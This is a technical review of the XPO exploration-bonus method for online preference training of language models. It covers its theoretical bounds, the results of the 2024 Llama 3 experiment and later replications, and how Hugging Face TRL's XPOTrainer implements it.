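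A high win rate against a weak opponent doesn't guarantee a high reward, so SE-POPO runs POPO repeatedly, using each output as the sampler for the next run. Suppose R_max is 5, each policy gives a single response, and every run gets within five percentage points of the best win rate. Against a sampler with reward 0, the best response wins 99.3% of the time, so POPO's output wins at least 94.3%, which requires a reward of at least 2.8. Against this new sampler, the best response wins about 90%, so the next output wins at least 85% and has a reward of at least 4.5. Chen and colleagues show that once a policy is at most one unit better than its sampler, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate.

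About R_max runs are enough, and the total number of comparisons grows as d · R_max^7/Δ², where d is the number of features in the preference model. At R_max = 5, R_max^7 is about 78,000.

SE-POPO's main theorem removes the exponential dependence on R_max, but it doesn't cover the family of examples in Proposition 2.1 that motivated XPO. The theorem requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T and the KL divergence of the best policy from π_ref to stay bounded. In those examples the divergence is 1/(8β), which grows without limit as β shrinks. The theorem also measures performance by reward alone instead of J_β, and it assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, though an appendix extends the result to more general models.

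### Lower bounds on comparing with π_ref

A bad upper bound might only reflect a weak proof rather than a flaw in the algorithm. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves lower bounds for the sampling schemes of existing optimistic methods. Its Proposition 1 concerns VPO's sampling and doesn't apply to XPO.

Proposition 2 covers the scheme that compares the current policy's response with one from π_ref. Its example has three responses, with rewards 0, R_max and R_max − 2, and π_ref gives each of the two good ones probability 1/κ. When κ is large, the comparison response is nearly always the bad one, and both good responses beat it nearly every time. The fitted reward is then R_max for both, so the policy splits its probability evenly between them. If β is at most 1 and κ is at most exp(R_max/β), then with probability at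 least 1/64 the shortfall is at least 0.01 in every round from the second up to min(κ, e^(R_max)/2). The actual shortfall in this example is close to 1 when β is small.

Li and Yan say only that XPO "can be viewed as" using this scheme. Their bonus is an average over π_ref, whereas XPO sums the log-probabilities of sampled responses. This difference doesn't matter in the case their proof relies on, where every response sampled from π_ref is the bad one and both good ones win every comparison with it. If the policy class allows all rewards between 0 and R_max, XPO's loss is also lowest when the bad response gets reward 0 and both good ones get R_max. The lower bound therefore also applies to XPO's actual loss, as long as it is minimised exactly.

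Some exponential dependence on R_max is thus a real property of XPO, but the size of the problem is less clear. At R_max = 5, the lower bound applies for only 74 rounds, while the upper bound contains a factor of 490 million. In this example, XPO also settles on two responses that are both far better than the usual one, though it can't tell which of the two is better.

Li and Yan's own algorithm compares responses from two successive policies, so the policy used for comparison improves during training. The bound on its total regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential factors. However, the analysis treats every response as a separate option, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of responses, so the bound is useless for language models as it stands.

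### Whether greedy sampling is enough at small β

Later results seem to weaken the case for a bonus, at least for fixed β. Wu and colleagues proved log T regret for greedy sampling, so its average shortfall is of order log T/T, which eventually beats XPO's 1/√T. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes a factor for the complexity of the reward class from their bound, but the bound still scales with β as (1/β) · e^(2/β), which is about 5 billion at β = 0.1 and 10^45 at β = 0.02.

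A greedy method that keeps π_ref when the losses tie cannot avoid some exponential factor in its sample complexity, because in the two-action example it still needs about 1/ε draws to sample a.

Logarithmic regret also takes many rounds to appear when β is small. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies K possible responses whose rewards the algorithm observes directly. Until T exceeds roughly K/β², every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some problem. Per round, this matches the 1/√T rate in XPO's theorem. With 1,000 responses and β = 0.02, the threshold is about 2.5 million rounds. An optimistic algorithm that adds an uncertainty margin to each estimated reward matches the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, and its regret has no factor exponential in 1/β.

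Optimism gives a similar result with preference comparisons. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for an optimistic algorithm with rewards between 0 and 1. For the usual KL penalty, the bound grows only in proportion to 1/β, though it also contains a measure of the reward class's complexity that can be large. The KL-regularised problem therefore doesn't require exponential dependence on 1/β, which comes from relying on passive sampling. However, the algorithm is much harder to run than XPO because each uncertainty estimate requires a search over pairs of reward functions.

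## Experiments and the TRL XPOTrainer

The May 2024 version of the XPO paper included one language model experiment, which Xie and colleagues called preliminary. It compared XPO with iterative DPO in the same setup, so the baseline was XPO with α = 0.

### The 2024 experiment

Both methods started from a supervised fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which stayed π_ref throughout. In each of three iterations, the current model generated two responses to each of about 20,000 new prompts, a separate preference model picked the better response, and training made two passes over the data with β = 0.1. The weight α was 1e-5 in the first iteration, 5e-6 in the second and 0 in the third.

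The two main tests were AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, chat benchmarks in which a stronger language model judges the answers against those of a fixed baseline model. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems.

| Iteration | α for XPO | AlpacaEval 2 (DPO / XPO) | Arena-Hard (DPO / XPO) | GSM8K (DPO / XPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e-5 | 23.27 / 22.14 | 19.2 / 18.7 | 77.79 / 76.57 |
| 2 | 5e-6 | 23.68 / 24.65 | 20.1 / 23.2 | 72.10 / 75.51 |
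| 3 | 0 | 27.33 / 29.35 | 24.9 / 27.2 | 72.93 / 75.97 |

The final XPO model was 2.0 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 points ahead on Arena-Hard. But Xie and colleagues warn that retraining with a different random seed can change the win rate on either benchmark by up to 3 or 4 points. They report only one run of each method, so the lead could be noise.

The timing of the gains does fit the idea that exploration helps. XPO was slightly behind on all three tests after the first iteration, when both methods trained on responses from π_ref, and moved ahead once it trained on responses from its own model. The last iteration had no bonus, so any effect of the bonus on the final scores came through the earlier iterations. Still, the gaps after the first iteration are only about one point, and noise could easily produce the same pattern.

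The bonus was also very weak. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each response's log-probability has magnitude β/2, or 0.05. For the bonus as written in Algorithm 1, the magnitude is α, which at 1e-5 is 5,000 times smaller. The two are equal only for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly with 99.99% confidence. This comparison somewhat understates the bonus's effect, because in this experiment the bonus pushed the log-probabilities of both responses down together, which the DPO loss doesn't resist. Even so, such a small change may have affected training much as a new random seed would.

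Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. XPO's 3-point lead on GSM8K is about 40 of the 1,319 test problems. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, XPO was 2 points behind DPO (59.74 against 61.79). XPO led on five of the nine academic benchmarks. The averages over all nine were almost identical, at 59.61 for XPO and 59.47 for DPO, and DPO's would be slightly higher if GSM8K were excluded.

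Xie and colleagues also compared XPO with Llama-3-8B-Flow-Final, a public model from the same training pipeline. Its developers generated eight responses per prompt, four times as many as XPO used, and trained on the best and worst. XPO scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 (29.35 against 31.70) and GSM8K (75.97 against 78.62) but higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1). Xie and colleagues took these results to suggest that XPO can match such methods with much less data. However, plain DPO with two responses per prompt also beat Llama-3-8B-Flow-Final on Arena-Hard, scoring 24.9, so the exploration bonus isn't needed to explain XPO's win over that model there.

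The experiment also departed from Algorithm 1 by drawing both responses from the current policy, which can fail at small β according to the same paper. The bonus applied to both responses in each pair, including the preferred one. Drawing both from the current policy made little difference to the sampling in the first iteration, because that policy was still π_ref, and the bonus was off in the third. The bonus therefore acted on responses from a policy other than π_ref only in the second iteration.

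The ICLR version of the paper omits the experiment from both the main text and the appendix. Xie and colleagues describe its focus as "purely theoretical", and they dropped the claim in the abstract that XPO was more sample-efficient in practice. A new theorem covers training with large batches and few policy updates, as in the experiment. Under this theorem, the number of updates needed to bring the shortfall below Δ is proportional to V_max · C_cov/Δ, up to logarithmic factors. With V_max = 5 and a coverability of only 2, getting the shortfall below 1 would take about ten updates if the constant were one. The experiment used three.

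### Comparisons by other groups

Chen and colleagues included XPO in their tests of SE-POPO, again with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three iterations. On AlpacaEval 2, iterative DPO scored 36.10, XPO scored 38.23, and SE-POPO did best with 40.12. XPO's 2.1-point lead over DPO is close to its lead in the 2024 experiment, so the result looks like a replication.

But Chen and colleagues tried five starting values of α, from 1e-5 to 0.1, and chose among them by performance on AlpacaEval. DPO has no α to tune. Picking the best of five noisy scores tends to raise XPO's reported score even if α makes no difference. XPO's lead was smaller on held-out prompts of the same kind as the training prompts (a win rate of 73.01% against 72.37%), and it was slightly behind on MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of ten (8.21 against 8.28).

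The chosen α was 1e-3 at first, a hundred times the value in the 2024 experiment, then 5e-4 and finally 0. XPO's answers on AlpacaEval were 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, which they think gives the model an incentive to write more by pushing down the log-ratio of the training responses. They also replaced π_ref with the newest model after every iteration, as SELM does.

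Chen and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that the bonus protects mathematical ability. In the 2024 experiment, DPO's GSM8K score dropped by almost 6 points between the first and second iterations. In their runs, DPO's score rose from 76.64 to 77.86 and then barely moved, finishing 0.7 points behind XPO. The gap between DPO and XPO on TruthfulQA shrank to 0.05 points.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* tests XPO on two models, using a reward model to measure how often the trained model beats its starting model. XPO had a higher win rate than DPO on Mistral (79.71% compared with 78.42%) but a lower one on Llama 3 (72.40% compared with 73.11%). XPO's average reward was slightly higher than DPO's on both models.

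This is the only one of the three papers that reports repeated runs, which cover DPO and the paper's own method, GEB, but not XPO. Over five runs, DPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 1.32 points on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama 3. XPO's win rate differs from DPO's by less than one standard deviation on both models. If XPO's scores vary as much as DPO's, reliably detecting a true gain of 1.3 points on Mistral would take about 16 runs of each method.

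Tuning is a problem here too. The main results use the best of several bonus weights from a list of five. If XPO's weight was chosen this way, using the same win rates as the final comparison, selection alone could add about 1.5 points on Mistral, which is more than XPO's lead.

GEB's repeated runs are more encouraging for exploration bonuses in general. Under the usual KL penalty, its three variants beat DPO by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and by 1.0 to 1.7 points on Llama 3. Five of these six gains were significant at the 5% level.

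Another GEB variant uses a bonus with the same formula as XPO's. It adds this bonus to a version of DPO with a forward KL penalty, which averages over responses from π_ref instead of responses from the policy. The bonus raised the average win rate from 50.83% to 51.86% on Mistral and from 66.62% to 67.99% on Llama 3, and both gains were significant. This is the closest thing to a repeated test of XPO's bonus, but the method differs from XPO in its KL penalty and in applying the bonus only to rejected responses.

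Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO, their method with a data-dependent bonus, consistently outperforms strong baselines. However, this is little evidence about whether XPO beats plain DPO.

None of the three XPO comparisons uses Algorithm 1's rule of drawing one response from the current policy and the other from a fixed π_ref. Chen and colleagues tested this rule using iterative DPO with no bonus. After two iterations, the win rate against the initial model was almost the same as when both responses came from the current policy (86.83% vs. 86.95%). After three, it was lower (89.44% vs. 91.24%). These appear to be single runs, but the lower win rate fits the theoretical concern about weak opponents.

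### Tests with rare good responses

Ordinary chat prompts are a poor test of XPO's main theoretical advantage, which appears when the initial model almost never gives a good response. *General Exploratory Bonus* reports two experiments closer to that case, though neither includes XPO.

The first is a simulation with 1,000 possible responses, where the best one starts with a low probability. DPO settled on a worse response, while all three GEB variants found the best one.

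The second uses mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers removed about 5,000 problems that the initial model could solve within two attempts, leaving about 12,000. After training, each model had 16 attempts at every test problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Averaged over three benchmarks, DPO solved 56.9% and the GEB variants solved between 61.9% and 62.8%. On the competition benchmark AIME 2025, the best variant solved 29.5% and DPO solved 23.2%.

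These gains are larger than any on the chat benchmarks, so exploration may matter more on hard problems. But failing a problem twice doesn't mean correct answers are very rare, since a model that solves it on 20% of attempts still fails twice in a row 64% of the time. Each training pair also needed one correct and one incorrect response, so a problem could contribute only after sampling found a correct answer. The experiment therefore doesn't test the extreme case in Proposition 2.1.

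### How the XPOTrainer works

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models with preference data and reinforcement learning, includes an implementation of XPO. Hugging Face's *XPO Trainer*, the documentation page for it, describes a method that combines the DPO loss with a reward model. The user supplies a model, a reward model and a dataset of prompts without responses. If the user doesn't supply a reference model, the trainer creates one. A training step then works roughly as follows:

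1. The model being trained and the reference model each write a completion for the prompt.
2. The reward model scores both completions, and the scores determine which one counts as chosen and which as rejected.
3. The trainer computes a DPO loss on the pair, adds the XPO term weighted by α, and updates the model.

The reward model replaces the human annotator and labels new comparisons throughout training. `XPOTrainer` is a subclass of `OnlineDPOTrainer`. Its settings class, `XPOConfig`, accepts every setting of the online DPO trainer and adds only α.

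| | Algorithm 1 | 2024 experiment | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the second response | π_ref | Current policy | Reference model |
| Responses in the bonus | The one from π_ref | Both in each pair | Presumably the reference model's |
| α | Constant, smaller for longer training | 1e-5, then 5e-6, then 0 | 1e-5 by default |
| Clipping in the bonus | None | Log-ratios limited to ±500 | None documented |
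| Reuse of old pairs | All earlier pairs | Not specified | None documented |

TRL's source for the second response is closer to Algorithm 1's than the 2024 experiment's was, so TRL uses the sampling rule that did slightly worse in Chen and colleagues' test. Unlike Algorithm 1, which minimises the loss exactly over all pairs so far, TRL takes gradient steps on batches of new completions.

Xie and colleagues clipped the bonus in the 2024 experiment for stability. They based the clipping on the theorem's limit on log-ratios, and at β = 0.1 a limit of 500 corresponds to V_max = 50. Because they clipped only the bonus, a response's log-ratio could still exceed 500, but the bonus would then stop pushing it further.

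The default α of 1e-5 matches the first iteration of the 2024 experiment. A user can pass a list of values, one for each epoch (a full pass over the prompts), and the trainer keeps the last value for any remaining epochs. With the default three epochs, the list 1e-5, 5e-6, 0 would follow the 2024 schedule for α, but the run would still differ from the experiment, which used a new set of prompts in each iteration.

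Hugging Face sets the default learning rate to 5e-7, the same as in the 2024 experiment. The default limit on new tokens is 64, which is too short for many chat answers or worked solutions. An optional penalty lowers the score of completions that reach the limit before finishing. According to the documentation, the trained model and the reward model should share a tokenizer and chat template, or the scores may be wrong.

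The trainer logs the DPO and XPO parts of the loss separately, so it is easy to see how small the bonus is. If the XPO part is α times the log-probability of the reference completion, a completion with a log-probability of −100 contributes −0.001 at the default α, while the DPO part starts at about 0.69.

Other logged values include the KL divergence, the entropy, the reward model's scores for each model's completions, and how often completions end with an end-of-sequence token. A rising KL divergence with falling scores suggests that the model is getting worse as it moves away from the reference model. If the trained model scores far above the reference model on nearly every prompt, it probably has little left to learn from the comparisons.

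The documentation's example trains a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in about an hour on eight GPUs. The documentation includes a sample answer from the trained model but no comparison with online DPO. Users can make that comparison by setting α to 0 and leaving everything else unchanged, ideally with several seeds for each setting. Switching to the ordinary online DPO trainer instead would also change where the second response comes from.

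In 2026, Hugging Face still labels XPO as experimental on its documentation page and warns that the API may change without notice. The page dates from when TRL's latest stable release was version 1.9.2, and Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists the newer version 1.10.0.
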